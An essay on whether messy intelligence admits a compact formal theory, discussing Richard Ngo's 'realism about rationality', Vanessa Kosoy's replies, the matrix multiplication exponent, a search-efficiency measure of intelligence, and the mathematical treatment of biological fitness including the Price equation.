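# Can messy intelligence be formalised? Humans, animals, neural networks and the comparison with biological fitness

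## The argument from messiness and the comparison with fitness

Intelligence is, roughly, the capacity to solve problems and reach goals in varied circumstances. Psychologists, neuroscientists and computer scientists all study it, but they share no theory of how it works and disagree about whether a short one exists. Humans make the question hard because their brains evolved among people who foraged, hunted, raised children and kept track of one another, yet some people now prove theorems about prime numbers. Proving theorems can have played no part in the evolution of those brains, and nobody can write down the procedure people use to do it.

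To formalise something is to describe it precisely enough to derive consequences from the description. A compact theory is a short set of principles that explains and predicts a wide range of cases. A messy system consists of many particular mechanisms, shaped by accident and local circumstance, and has no short description as a whole. Generality is competence across many kinds of task, including kinds that neither evolution nor training selected for. Human intelligence seems to be both messy and general. Because it seems messy, a full account of it might be a long catalogue of mechanisms, but its generality suggests that they share something a theory could capture.

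### Momentum, fitness and intelligence

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, took up this question in "Realism about rationality", an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong. *Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page on the debate that followed, dates the phrase to that essay, in September 2018. Anna Salamon, Stephen Rayhawk and János Kramár had asked much the same question in 2010, calling it "the intelligibility of intelligence". Ngo starts from three properties that are useful for describing and predicting things: momentum, evolutionary fitness and intelligence. He thinks momentum and fitness differ sharply in how far they can be formalised, and he asks which of them intelligence resembles.

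In classical mechanics, momentum is mass times velocity, p = mv. A ball of 2 kilograms moving at 3 metres per second has a momentum of 6 kilogram-metres per second, and its colour, material and history make no difference. The same equation applies to a planet. Physicists can also prove results about momentum, such as that the total stays constant in a collision when no outside force acts.

Fitness is an organism's expected reproductive success in a given environment. Biology makes little sense without the concept, but no biologist can write a simple equation that gives an organism's fitness from its more basic traits. For example, dark wings hide a moth on sooty bark but expose it on pale bark, and how much that matters depends on which birds are nearby, how well they see, and what else the moth does to avoid them. Ngo thinks there are good reasons to expect that no simple equation exists,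 and that the rule linking traits to fitness is so complicated that stating it would mean describing the organism's whole body, its genes and its surroundings.

One critic objected that fitness already has a perfectly good definition, the expected number of descendants. Ngo answered that one can define intelligence in the same way, as expected performance on a broad set of tasks. Such a definition specifies what to measure, but he was asking for a model of how fitness or intelligence works. On that reading, the contrast with momentum still holds, but it is narrower. It concerns the rule that relates traits to fitness, and leaves open how much exact theory biologists can build once they have measured fitness.

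Realism about rationality is Ngo's name for the mindset in which intelligence and reasoning are more like momentum than like fitness. The name is a parallel to moral realism, the view that there are moral facts. He says people with this mindset find these ideas natural: that a simple and powerful framework describes intelligence in general, that there is one ideal theory of how to make decisions, that a given body of evidence fixes how strongly one ought to believe a claim, and that contradictory preferences are a serious defect even when they do no visible harm. He doesn't say that all of these are false, but he doesn't accept AIXI as a vindication of the first. AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that weighs every computable hypothesis about its environment, and it takes only a few lines to state. Ngo refuses to count it as a theory of intelligence for the same reason that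 he wouldn't count physics as a simple and powerful description of biology. The laws of physics may govern every cell, but they explain very little about why an animal has kidneys.

The essay grew out of a conversation about morality. Ngo had said that evolution left people with a jumble of moral intuitions and that it was fine to accept some contradictions among them. A friend replied that this was like having an intuition that 51 is prime and adopting it as an axiom (51 is 3 times 17), and that if Ngo were scaled up into a far more intelligent being, the contradiction would break his thinking. Ngo doubted this, because a much smarter agent could still be oddly modular, as humans are, and there might be no single correct way to scale a person up. They disagreed partly about whether greater intelligence would remove this kind of messiness.

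He expressed the same doubt using the model everyone has of people as consistent agents with beliefs and goals. The model is wrong in detail but works well in daily life, and the question is how well it extends to minds far more capable than ours. It might be like Newton's physics, which remains a good approximation until speeds become extreme. Or it might be like cave dwellers' physical intuitions applied to outer space, where they are no good even as a starting point.

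### What depended on the answer

Ngo tied his doubts to a dispute about how to make AI safe. Agent foundations is research that seeks a mathematical theory of reasoning and goal-directed systems. The Alignment Forum's topic page *Agent Foundations* describes the field as an attempt to clear up fundamental confusions about minds that pursue goals. These include how a mind can reason about a world too large for it to consider whole, and how it can reason without knowing everything its beliefs imply. For example, a person can accept all the axioms of arithmetic without knowing whether some forty-digit number is prime. If intelligence resembles momentum, researchers might answer such questions on paper before anyone builds a very capable AI, and the answers might hold whatever the machine looks like inside. If it resembles fitness, they would probably do better to study the particular systems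 that engineers make.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, had the largest stake in this. By its own account, MIRI focused on agent foundations from 2013, then shifted its main effort in 2017 to research that involved more engineering. It began to scale back its alignment work in late 2020 and 2021 (MIRI, 2024), and started to turn towards governance and public awareness in 2023. Abram Demski (2024) reported in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that the institute had eliminated its agent foundations team, and his job with it. MIRI said it put policy and communications first because they looked like the most promising way to serve its mission. That is a judgement about priorities, and is little evidence about whether a theory of agents exists. Other groups continued the work, including Dovetail. Its *Our research agenda* proposes to formalise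 the arguments that powerful AI threatens human survival, because the conceptual versions give little precise guidance on how to proceed safely.

### The argument in steps

Ngo's remarks on messiness take up two sentences of the essay. Spelled out, they run:

1. Intelligence in humans, in animals and in neural networks is messy.
2. Messiness lowers the chance that a compact theory of intelligence exists.
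3. Objection: human intelligence works in many fields that it never evolved for, which suggests that there is a compact theory after all.
4. Reply: an animal can be fit in an environment that is new to it, and this doesn't imply that anyone can easily formalise fitness.

Ngo's premise about messiness covers human concepts and inferences as well as brains, since most everyday reasoning links vague ideas and recognises patterns, and looks nothing like a proof. It also covers neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on very many numerical weights that training adjusts, because in 2018 they were the closest replica of intelligence that anyone had built.

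People who favour theory can accept this premise. Nate Soares of MIRI expects the first minds that humanity makes to be a "terrible spaghetti-code mess", a pile of kludges with no separate component that holds the goal. A commenter quoted that forecast against the field in the discussion of *Agent foundations* (2025), an essay by Alex Altair, who finds it hard even to think how experiments would bear on his work. The commenter asked whether, if the first powerful minds are a mess and the theory explains nothing about current AI or living humans, it would apply to the machines that people build. The complaint is about usefulness, since a theory might describe what all capable minds have in common and still give an engineer little help with a particular one.

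The messiness of intelligence is probabilistic evidence against a theory of it, and the strength of that evidence depends heavily on what one compares intelligence with. In 2018 a forum user called Villiam told Ngo a story about astronomy. Centuries ago, one group insists that the planets must follow a simple rule and picks circles. Another insists that nature allows only approximations, with exceptions everywhere. The first group is wrong about circles, but its successors find the laws, because the second group has no reason to keep looking. Ngo agreed about planets, saying that their motion is relatively easy to formalise and that astronomers could only observe, never experiment. He then asked Villiam to imagine the same two groups trying to find out what makes people happy, or what makes new companies succeed. The second group would make progress by experimenting, while the first might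 spend years on elegant equations that rest on unjustified simplifications. Ngo thought that instinctively turning to physics when thinking about intelligence was a very good example of the mindset he was describing.

Each of them picked the comparison that suited him, and neither comparison shows where intelligence belongs. Ngo places intelligence nearer to happiness and start-ups because it is messy. This reason is only moderately strong, because a messy object can be an instance of something tidy. The coastline of Africa has no simple equation, but geologists still have a fairly general account of how continents form and move.

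Ngo partly grants the objection from generality. He says that the human ability to work in unfamiliar domains supports realism about rationality, but replies that the support is weaker than it looks. Rabbits evolved in south-western Europe and multiplied across Australia, yet nobody infers from this that a short formula links a rabbit's traits to its number of descendants. Success in new surroundings can therefore occur without a simple rule for fitness, and the same may be true of intelligence.

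Bayes' rule shows how much difference the reply makes. The odds that a compact theory exists, given generality, equal the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the probability of such generality with a compact theory to its probability without one. Suppose the mess has left someone with a 20 per cent credence in a compact theory, or odds of 1 to 4. If she thinks generality is four times as likely with a compact theory as without one, her odds become even and her credence rises to 50 per cent. The case of fitness might persuade her that wide-ranging success is common enough without any simple rule, and that the ratio is only 1.5, which would put her credence at about 27 per cent. If the comparison persuades her completely, the ratio is 1 and her credence returns to 20 per cent.

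The reply blocks or weakens the inference from generality to a compact theory, but it doesn't show that intelligence resists theory. It would count against a compact theory only if generality were less likely with such a theory than without one, and nothing about animals in new environments suggests that. Anyone who quotes the reply as evidence that intelligence resists theory is therefore relying on the messiness of brains and networks alone. The reply also assumes that an animal's success in a new place is comparable to a mathematician's success with primes. Ngo offers this analogy in half a sentence and doesn't defend it.

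Ngo wrote that the essay was meant mainly to explain his position rather than justify it, and called it an attempt to gesture at vague intuitions. In the discussion afterwards he described his view as a default scepticism about whether intelligence can be formalised, since most things can't be. This puts the burden of proof on the realist, and whether it belongs there depends on the starting point. Ngo says in the essay that history makes him "quite optimistic about using maths to describe things in general", and that he adjusts downwards from there for intelligent thought, where a realist would adjust upwards. Someone who shares that optimism could reasonably ask for more than two sentences of argument before adjusting very far. Ngo later recast the point as one about the limit of arbitrarily high intelligence, and later still came close to endorsing the view he had criticised.

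Part of the trouble was that, as *Something like realism about rationality* observes, people disagreed even about what the disagreement was. On its reading, Ngo doubted that there was any mathematical theory of real-world reasoners to discover. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, sided with him against MIRI's programme, but because he worried that such theories would always be too imprecise to build much on.

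## What it means to formalise something messy

Some of this confusion comes from the word "formalise", which can stand for four different achievements:

- a measure: an exact definition of a property, precise enough to tell people what to count;
- a trait formula: a rule that gives the property from more basic facts about whatever has it;
- a class law: a statement that holds for every member of a large class of systems, however much they differ inside;
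- a recipe: instructions for building an instance.

For the steam engine, the recipe, the measure and the class law came at different times. Engineers had a recipe in 1712, when Thomas Newcomen built an engine that pumped water out of a coal mine. A century later, Cornish mine owners were comparing engines by how much water each one lifted per bushel of coal, which is a measure. Nobody had a class law until Sadi Carnot published the reasoning behind one in 1824. In its modern form, the law is that an engine running between a hot source and cold surroundings can turn at most the fraction 1 − T(cold)/T(hot) of its heat into work, with temperatures measured from absolute zero. Between 500 and 300 kelvins the limit is 40 per cent, whether the engine runs on steam, air or anything else. A trait formula for one particular engine would have to cover its leaking valves and the scale in its boiler,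 which Carnot's limit leaves out.

A trait formula can also exist without a recipe. We can calculate a star's light output L from its radius R and surface temperature T using the equation L = 4πR²σT⁴, where σ is a constant of nature, even though nobody can build a star.

Ngo's claim that no biologist can write down an equation for fitness is about a trait formula. Step 2 of his argument, that messiness lowers the chance of a compact theory, is strongest for formulas of this kind. If a system consists of many particular mechanisms, a short formula that starts from those mechanisms is unlikely, unless the details average out as the motions of molecules do in a gas. Messiness matters much less for a measure, since a scrapyard can be weighed however disordered it is. It is also poor evidence against a recipe, since a training procedure that fits on a few pages can produce a neural network with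 billions of weights that nobody knows how to interpret. The best objection to Ngo concerns the remaining kind of formalisation, class laws.

### One point in the space of minds

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of agents for AI safety, made that objection in the discussion of Ngo's essay. She was also the critic who said that fitness already has a good definition. Kosoy accepts that brains are messy, because a brain has to suit its biological hardware, its owner's particular goals and a limited range of environments, and because it carries arbitrary flaws that were mild enough to leave it intelligent. But these are facts about one mind or one species. She thinks a theory of intelligence describes the whole space of possible minds, of which the human mind is one rather arbitrary point.

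She makes the comparison with Africa's coastline. Africa is one continent among all the continents on all the planets in the universe. She expects the physics of planets to be fairly simple, and that physics determines which shapes continents can take and which are likely.

I think this defeats the quickest version of step 2. Every steam engine would leak and rust whether or not Carnot's limit held, so studying the leaks would tell an engineer almost nothing about whether there was a limit. Similarly, if brains would be messy with or without a class law of intelligence, their messiness is hardly evidence against one.

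However, a class law requires the members of the class to have something in common. Continents share the processes that form them, and heat engines share a physical constraint. Best-selling novels appear every year but may share little beyond their sales. Kosoy suggests that minds share the problem of learning from limited data with limited computation. Computational learning theory, a branch of computer science, already offers proven guarantees about how well certain algorithms will do on new cases after training on a sample. Ngo agreed that this theory is evidence for realism about rationality, but he doubted that it would help much as people built more capable agents.

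He also suspected that any laws covering the whole class would have little content. Biologists can say that sexually reproducing species adapt faster to new environments, and a similar law of intelligence might be that agents with more computing power do better in new environments. Kosoy had conceded part of this. She said that models of evolution could help someone build a better evolution, but that building a better bird requires models of birds, which will be much messier. Her objection therefore preserves the possibility of a compact theory, but only one that doesn't describe any particular mind in detail.

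### Burning logs

*Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, a chapter of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), makes the same point with fire. No two logs burn in exactly the same way. The flames spread differently and the embers fly in different directions. People still learned what fire is, why it happens and how to control it, though an ancient philosopher might have concluded that nobody would ever understand it. He might have been right that nobody would ever predict which splinter becomes the first ember to float west.

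The supplement adds a reason why the philosopher could have hoped for this. Fire occurs repeatedly in similar ways, which suggests a stable underlying process, whereas last week's winning lottery numbers came up once and there is nothing more to understand about them. According to the supplement, intelligence is like fire in this respect, since it appears in every human being and blind evolution produced it.

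Repetition is evidence of a common cause, but it's weaker evidence that the cause has a short explanation. Fire turned out to have one, in chemistry. New companies also succeed repeatedly, but Ngo cited them as a subject where elegant equations would waste people's time. The philosopher couldn't tell from the flames alone which kind of case fire was.

The supplement accepts that there may be no complete and short description of how a large language model works, because the mechanisms behind one behaviour may be spread across a thousand different places, and that ChatGPT might stay hard to understand after decades of study. Ngo could agree with all of this, but the supplement disagrees with him that one messy mind makes intelligence in general impossible to understand. It gives the counterexample of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which was superhuman at chess and which people understand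 completely because programmers wrote it by hand.

### Whether a theory of reasoning has to be simple

So far the argument is only that a compact theory could exist. Kosoy also argued that we should expect one. She said we expect a simple theory of fundamental physics but not of Africa, because physics is unique and fundamental, while Africa is an arbitrary example of its kind. She considered rationality in some sense more fundamental than physics, since it consists of the rules for forming correct theories, and people used those rules to find physics. Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations deserve preference, should therefore lead us to expect a simple theory of rationality.

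Another commenter objected that the physical world comes first and everything else is a model of it. Kosoy answered that physics, as she used the word, is itself a set of models, and that Occam's razor is a rule about models and doesn't apply to the world directly.

Ngo replied that mathematics lets us analyse tic-tac-toe, and mathematics is much more complex than tic-tac-toe. He expected Kosoy to find this unsatisfactory and put off a fuller answer, but I think the reply is stronger than he suggested. Her argument relies on the inference that rationality is at least as simple as physics because people use rationality to find physics. His example shows that such inferences can fail, as does the telescope, which is more complicated than the laws of motion it helped astronomers to confirm.

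Mathematics offers some support for her view. The axioms that most mathematicians work from fit on a page, even though the theorems fill libraries, so mathematics arguably has simple rules with vast consequences. Intelligence could be like that too, but we need an independent reason to believe that it is, and Occam's razor doesn't supply one. It helps people choose among theories that fit the evidence, but it doesn't guarantee that any of those theories will be short.

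The argument also conflates a standard for reasoning with the things that reason. Bayes' rule is a standard that fits on one line, but the physicists who discovered quantum mechanics hardly ever calculated with it. They relied on analogy, guesswork and years of argument. The mess that Ngo described is in the minds, so even if Kosoy is right that the standard must be simple, it remains open how a mind with a limited brain comes anywhere near it.

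### Matrix multiplication

The discussion's one test case with exact numbers is matrix multiplication. A commenter who had shared Kosoy's view until reading Ngo used this example to point out that a general-purpose computer solving a simple mathematical problem can be as messy as a brain. The commenter concluded that "algorithms don't get simpler as they get better".

A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers. In the schoolbook way of multiplying two n-by-n matrices, each entry of the answer comes from a row of the first matrix and a column of the second. The n pairs of numbers are multiplied and the results added up. The answer has n² entries and each takes n multiplications, so the total is n³ multiplications, or eight for two-by-two matrices.

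In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices using seven multiplications instead of the usual eight. Let the first matrix have the rows (a, b) and (c, d), and the second the rows (e, f) and (g, h). The top right entry of the answer is af + bh. Strassen computes the products a(f − h) and (a + b)h, which add up to af − ah + ah + bh = af + bh. This takes two multiplications, as many as the usual method needs for one entry, but each product is used again in another entry. With five more products of the same sort, he gets all four entries.

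The letters can also stand for whole blocks of a larger matrix, so the same trick can be used again to multiply the blocks. Each time the matrix doubles in size, the number of products grows sevenfold, compared with eightfold for the schoolbook method. For an n × n matrix, the number of products therefore grows as n^(log₂7), or about n^2.81. For matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, Xataka's *Hemos pasado 57 años buscando el 'santo grial' de las multiplicaciones* gives 1,073,741,824 products by the schoolbook method and 282,475,249 by Strassen's.

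Mathematicians write ω (omega) for the lowest exponent that any method can approach. It can't be less than 2 because any method has to write out n² entries, as Alman and Vassilevska Williams note. The table lists the main improvements on Strassen's first result.

| Year | Upper bound on ω | Source of the improvement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1969 | 2.81 | Strassen's seven products |
| 1987 | 2.479 | Strassen's laser method |
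| 1990 | 2.376 | Coppersmith and Winograd's extension of it |
| August 2026 | 2.371177 | numerical optimisation of the same approach |
| October 2026 | 2.25 | a new argument from OpenAI |

For most of this history the commenter was right. *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* (Li, 2026) describes how Strassen found an efficient way to compute a bundle of small matrix products together. The products overlapped in a way that kept him from merging them into one large product, so his laser method discards part of the bundle until the remaining products no longer overlap. Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd applied a stronger version of the method to a different bundle, and for more than thirty years every improvement came from a finer analysis of that bundle.

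The gains became tiny and the methods very elaborate. In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026) reached 2.371177 by reformulating a large optimisation problem and designing a new algorithm to solve it. They then refined the algorithm with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses language models to improve programs. *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (2026) lowered the figure by about another 0.00002.

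Kosoy replied to the commenter that a theory of matrix multiplication could be clean even if the algorithms were not. She thought one of two outcomes was likely. In the first, an algorithm simple enough for human mathematicians to find and understand achieves the best exponent, and they can prove that nothing does better. In the second, the algorithms grow more complex without limit as they approach the best exponent, finding them takes an infeasible amount of computation, and mathematicians can prove this. Either way, people would understand how hard matrix multiplication is, and she expected them to understand intelligence in the same sense.

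In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof that ω is at most 9/4, or 2.25. Li argues that the central step is a single lemma, which says that one can merge the overlapping products with negligible overhead if one takes enough copies of the bundle. Applying the lemma once to the bundle that Strassen studied in 1987 gives an exponent of 3 log(q + 1)/log(2q), where q is a whole number that sets the size of the bundle. With q = 3 this is less than 2.322, already well below what decades of refinement had achieved. OpenAI reached 2.25 by starting from the multiplication of polynomials instead. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) extended the result from the complex numbers to every field, meaning every system of numbers with the usual rules for adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing.

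OpenAI's proof also separates a class law from a recipe. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a study of the mathematics that OpenAI released, describes it as a 13-page argument that is non-constructive: it establishes the exponent without producing an algorithm that reaches it. The recipe came within weeks. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, wrote down an explicit method that works by block recursion, as Strassen's does. One chooses a whole number c, and the construction then gets as close as one likes to the exponent

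(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c).

For c = 10 this is about 2.367, which already beats every result from the laser method. For c = 100 it is about 2.261, and as c grows it tends to 9/4. Getting closer to 9/4 requires larger and larger identities in place of Strassen's seven products, so the individual algorithms grow without limit. But the same rule generates all of them, and only its inputs change.

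On 24 November 2026 OpenAI published a 111-page preprint which claims that nobody can go below 9/4. iXBT's *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026), a Russian news report, describes the claim that any arithmetic procedure for multiplying two n-by-n matrices needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, not counting additions. The proof assumes that a faster method exists and uses it to build circuits for another task, checking that several lists contain no repeated items, that are smaller than the minimum size mathematicians have already established. OpenAI also supplied a version that a computer can check in the proof language Lean, but it covers only procedures without division. iXBT found no independent review announced at the time, and Xataka notes that OpenAI had to withdraw three papers in October because of a sign error. The upper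 bound of 9/4 is much more certain, since several mathematicians have published their own proofs of it.

If the lower bound is correct, the conjecture that Kosoy cited in 2018, that ω = 2, is false. Her broader prediction would still be supported, because there would be an exact answer and a proof that it is the best possible. One detail would differ: in her first scenario, human mathematicians could find the algorithm and the proof themselves, whereas an unnamed AI model wrote the manuscript of the lower bound, and mathematicians have not yet shown that they can follow it.

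The commenter's slogan has held up less well. In October 2026 a shorter argument gave a much better exponent, although the record up to August had suggested that better exponents need ever more intricate methods. Part of the mess had come from the approach people were using. This should make us a little less confident when we infer from the state of a field that its subject has no compact theory. But it is only one case, and it comes from pure mathematics, where hidden order is more common than elsewhere.

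The new results don't address the commenter's other point, that machine learning can produce an algorithm that works well but has a very long description and is hard to prove anything about. Human intelligence may be such an algorithm, in which case we might never find one that is as strong and easier to reason about. Every method in the table came with a proof that it works, so we can't use the history of matrix multiplication to judge how common unprovable successes are. The clean theory also didn't produce a useful program. Pass calls his algorithm "galactic", meaning its hidden constants are so large that it would be useless for real matrices, and Kosoy had noted that the schoolbook method is good enough for most practical purposes.

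Kosoy is right that a problem can have a tidy theory even when its best solutions are unwieldy. But matrix multiplication is easier to formalise than intelligence because everyone agrees on what the task is, when an answer is correct and how to count the steps. She said that a theory of intelligence would have to define intelligence before it could predict how intelligence depends on computing power and other quantities, and people have not agreed on a definition.

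### Intelligence as efficient search

One recent proposal offers an exact measure. Chis-Ciure and Levin, in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0* (2025), treat intelligence as efficiency in searching for a solution, and they apply the idea to organisms without brains as well as with them. They describe a problem by five things: the states a system can be in, the moves it can make and what each costs, the moves that are physically impossible, a way of scoring states, and how far ahead the system looks. They then compare the system with one that moves at random within the same limits:

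K = log₁₀(cost of random search / cost of the system's own search).

A system that does no better than chance has K = 0, while one with K = 3 reaches its goal a thousand times more efficiently than blind search.

Their simpler example is *Dictyostelium*, an amoeba that follows a chemical trail towards food. They estimate how long a random walk would take to cover 100 micrometres, about ten cell lengths, by dividing the square of the distance by the cell's rate of random spread, 30 to 40 square micrometres per minute. The result is 15,000 to 20,000 seconds. Real amoebae need about 100 seconds, so K is between 2.18 and 2.30. Another common formula for random walks halves the estimated time, which lowers K only slightly, to about 1.9 or 2.

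The other example is a flatworm. Barium chloride makes the heads of most of these worms disintegrate, but a worm that stays in the solution grows a new head that tolerates the chemical by day 37. About 2,700 gene transcripts differ in activity between the new head and an ordinary one. Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that tolerance needs the right change in ten of these, which gives about 5.6 × 10²⁷ combinations to try. If each of the worm's roughly 100,000 stem cells tested a new combination every 30 hours, testing them all would take about 6 × 10²⁷ seconds. The worm takes 3.2 million seconds, so K is about 21.

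This figure depends heavily on the assumption of ten genes. If five had been enough, the same calculation would give a K of about 8.6. The estimate also assumes that only one combination works and counts the time to try them all. If a million combinations worked, random search would find one about a million times sooner, and K would fall by about 6. Chis-Ciure and Levin consider ten genes very cautious, and they acknowledge that K is only as good as the model of random search behind it. They consider it a strength of the measure that researchers have to state such choices and can see how they affect the result. That seems fair, but it also means we shouldn't read the worm's 21 and the amoeba's 2 as points on one scale of intelligence.

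K is an exact measure once someone has specified the problem. It isn't a trait formula, because we have to observe how long the amoeba or the worm takes, and the definition gives no way to derive that time from the organism's parts. It also gives no method for building an efficient searcher. Chis-Ciure and Levin prove one general statement, that K adds up over independent stages of a search. A hundredfold saving followed by a tenfold saving gives 2 + 1 = 3. This holds for every system, but only because logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so we learn nothing from it about what intelligent systems have in common.

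K also applies to only one problem at a time. Deep Blue would score very high at chess, but we couldn't tell from that score whether it could do anything else. K therefore leaves out the generality that made people look for a compact theory.

### A deliberately loose definition

In *Intelligent Behaviour*, the philosopher Coelho Mollo (2022) restores generality but gives up exactness. He wants one notion of intelligence that psychologists, animal researchers and AI researchers can all use. It shouldn't favour any species or inner mechanism, or living things over machines. It should be useful in ways that the notions of cognition and rationality aren't, and stay reasonably close to how scientists use the word. He proposes that a system is intelligent if its behaviour is, often enough, general (appropriate in many different circumstances), flexible (changing suitably when circumstances change),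 goal-directed (suited to goals the system plausibly has) and adaptive (improving with past experience).

Coelho Mollo leaves "often enough" vague on purpose. He doubts that most interesting scientific concepts have strict definitions, and he says researchers should settle borderline cases by asking whether it is useful to call the system intelligent. This helps him answer an old objection from the philosopher Ned Block, who imagined a machine that stores a sensible response to every possible input in a gigantic table and looks up the right one. Block argued that such a machine would behave intelligently but plainly wouldn't be intelligent. Coelho Mollo replies that the laws of nature rule such a machine out, and that a working characterisation is allowed to fail in contrived cases. This is a reasonable answer for a scientist who needs to sort real animals and machines, but someone who wants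 to prove theorems about all possible minds can't use it, because a theorem has to hold in the contrived cases too.

Coelho Mollo's account also weakens the supplement's appeal to Deep Blue. He says that such a program isn't intelligent, because it makes rational choices in only one narrow domain. If he is right, Deep Blue, a superhuman system that people understand completely, is not an example of a general mind, and people may understand it partly because it is so narrow.

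Coelho Mollo offers no trait formula, class law or recipe, and he expects explanations to differ from one family of systems to another. The usual account in cognitive science is that intelligent behaviour comes from computation over internal representations, states that stand for things in the world. He thinks this explains only part of intelligent behaviour. Rich, language-like representations may account for the most general and flexible behaviour, simpler creatures may need only something like a map, and in nearly every case the body and the surroundings also contribute.

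If intelligence has as many mechanisms as he expects, no single trait formula can cover all of it, because the relevant traits change from system to system. A class law could still hold, just as Carnot's limit covers both steam engines and petrol engines despite their different mechanisms. But Carnot's limit relates heat to work, which engineers can measure, and nobody has yet found a way to measure how far behaviour is "appropriate in a variety of different circumstances".

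## How far biological fitness has been formalised

Ngo picked fitness as his example of a useful property that nobody can reduce to a simple equation, yet biologists have built a large mathematical theory around it. Both can be true because the word is used in two ways. The philosopher Elliott Sober calls fitness both an ecological descriptor and a mathematical predictor in *Two Faces of Fitness* (2001). A biologist who says that thick fur makes a fox fit for the Arctic is describing how the animal suits its surroundings. If she gives one type of fox a fitness of 1.2, the number goes into an equation that predicts which type will spread.

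### Expected offspring

An organism's fitness can't simply be the number of offspring it leaves, because that number also depends on luck. If lightning killed one of two identical twins before it bred, and the other went on to have offspring, the survivor would count as fitter even though both had the same traits. This definition would also reduce "the survival of the fittest" to the claim that the organisms with the most offspring have the most offspring.

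In 1979 Susan Mills and John Beatty proposed a remedy, now called the propensity interpretation, which treats fitness as a disposition, like fragility. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, and an organism can be disposed to leave many offspring even if it dies before it has any. Its fitness is its expected number of offspring, found by multiplying each possible number by its probability and adding the results. An animal with an even chance of leaving no offspring or four has a fitness of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.

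This average can overstate long-term growth, because populations grow by multiplication. Suppose an annual plant leaves 1.5 offspring per head in wet years and 0.6 in dry years, and wet and dry years alternate. Its average is 1.05, so it seems to be growing by 5 per cent a year. But 100 plants become 150 after a wet year and 90 after the next dry year, because 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. After twenty years only about 35 remain. A rival type that also starts with 100 plants but leaves exactly one offspring per head every year still has 100, despite its lower average.

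The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness*, a survey of the philosophical debate, gives more cases of this kind. A bird that hatches more chicks than it can feed may lose them all, whereas a smaller brood would have survived. Types with the same average number of offspring can also grow at very different rates. One that leaves two offspring every generation has 1,024 descendants after ten generations, while one that alternates between one and three has 243. (The survey gives 512 for the steadier type, which is the figure after nine generations.) But selection sometimes favours variation when average fitness is low.

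The philosopher Robert Brandon tried to allow for all this with a correction term:

fitness = expected number of offspring − f(E, σ²).

Here E is the environment and σ² is the variance in offspring numbers. Brandon called f a dummy function because biologists can specify it only after studying the particular case, so his formula is a template for definitions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, f would also need an indefinite number of further terms, since every successful way of reproducing provokes counter-strategies among competitors.

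Charles Pence and Grant Ramsey offered a single definition in 2013 by looking at the long run. They consider all the lines of descent that an individual might found, and how large each would be after t generations. If N(t) is that size and E[ ] is an average weighted by probability, then

F = exp( limit of (1/t) × E[ln N(t)] as t grows without end ).

The logarithm turns repeated multiplication into addition, and the exponential turns the result back into a growth factor per generation. For the plant with wet and dry years, F is the square root of 0.9, or about 0.95, so the formula correctly shows the type shrinking by about 5 per cent a year. The steady rival has an F of 1. Pence and Ramsey can also explain why an organism that always leaves one offspring is fitter than one with an equal chance of leaving none or two. Both average one offspring, but the second organism's line is almost certain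 to die out eventually.

Under this definition, F is zero if every possible line eventually becomes extinct, so if all life on Earth will end one day, every organism alive has the same fitness. To get useful numbers, biologists have to imagine that the environment continues indefinitely and that population sizes don't fluctuate chaotically.

They also have to know what counts as a descendant. An aspen grove may have thousands of trunks on one root system, and it isn't obvious whether a new trunk is an offspring or just growth. Some termites farm a fungus that evolves together with them but reproduces separately. Cases like these led the biologist Leigh Van Valen to measure fitness by the energy that a group of organisms controls, and the philosopher Frédéric Bouchard to measure it by how likely a lineage is to persist. Kosoy conceded in the discussion of Ngo's essay that "descendant" is less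 exact than momentum, but she thought it precise enough in normal conditions, as it is for rabbits and most other animals.

### The Price equation

Once biologists have fitness values, they can calculate how a population will change. The most general way to do this comes from George Price, who published it in 1970. Let z be the amount of some trait that an individual has, and w the number of offspring it leaves. Write z̄ and w̄ for the averages over the population. If offspring have exactly the same trait as their parents, the average in the next generation counts each parent once for every offspring it left, which makes it E(wz)/w̄. The change from one generation to the next is therefore

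Δz̄ = E(wz)/w̄ − z̄ = [E(wz) − w̄z̄]/w̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄.

The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive when individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring.

For example, suppose half the members of a population have a trait (z = 1) and leave three offspring each, while the other half lack it (z = 0) and leave one each. Then E(wz) is 1.5, w̄ is 2 and z̄ is 0.5, so the covariance is 1.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5. Dividing by w̄ gives a rise of 0.25, so the trait's share goes from 0.5 to 0.75. A direct count gives the same result. Two carriers leave six offspring and two non-carriers leave two, so six of the eight offspring are carriers.

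Offspring don't always match their parents, so the full equation has a second term, E(wδ)/w̄, where δ is the average trait value of a parent's offspring minus the parent's own. If a tenth of the carriers' offspring lose the trait, this term is 0.5 × 3 × (−0.1)/2 = −0.075, and the share rises only to 0.675.

The Price equation holds for every population because it is an algebraic identity. It would hold equally well for library books in a flood, with w = 1 for the books that survive and w = 0 for the rest. For the same reason, it takes the offspring numbers, here three and one, as given. It can't explain why carriers leave three offspring or predict whether they will still leave three when they make up most of the population.

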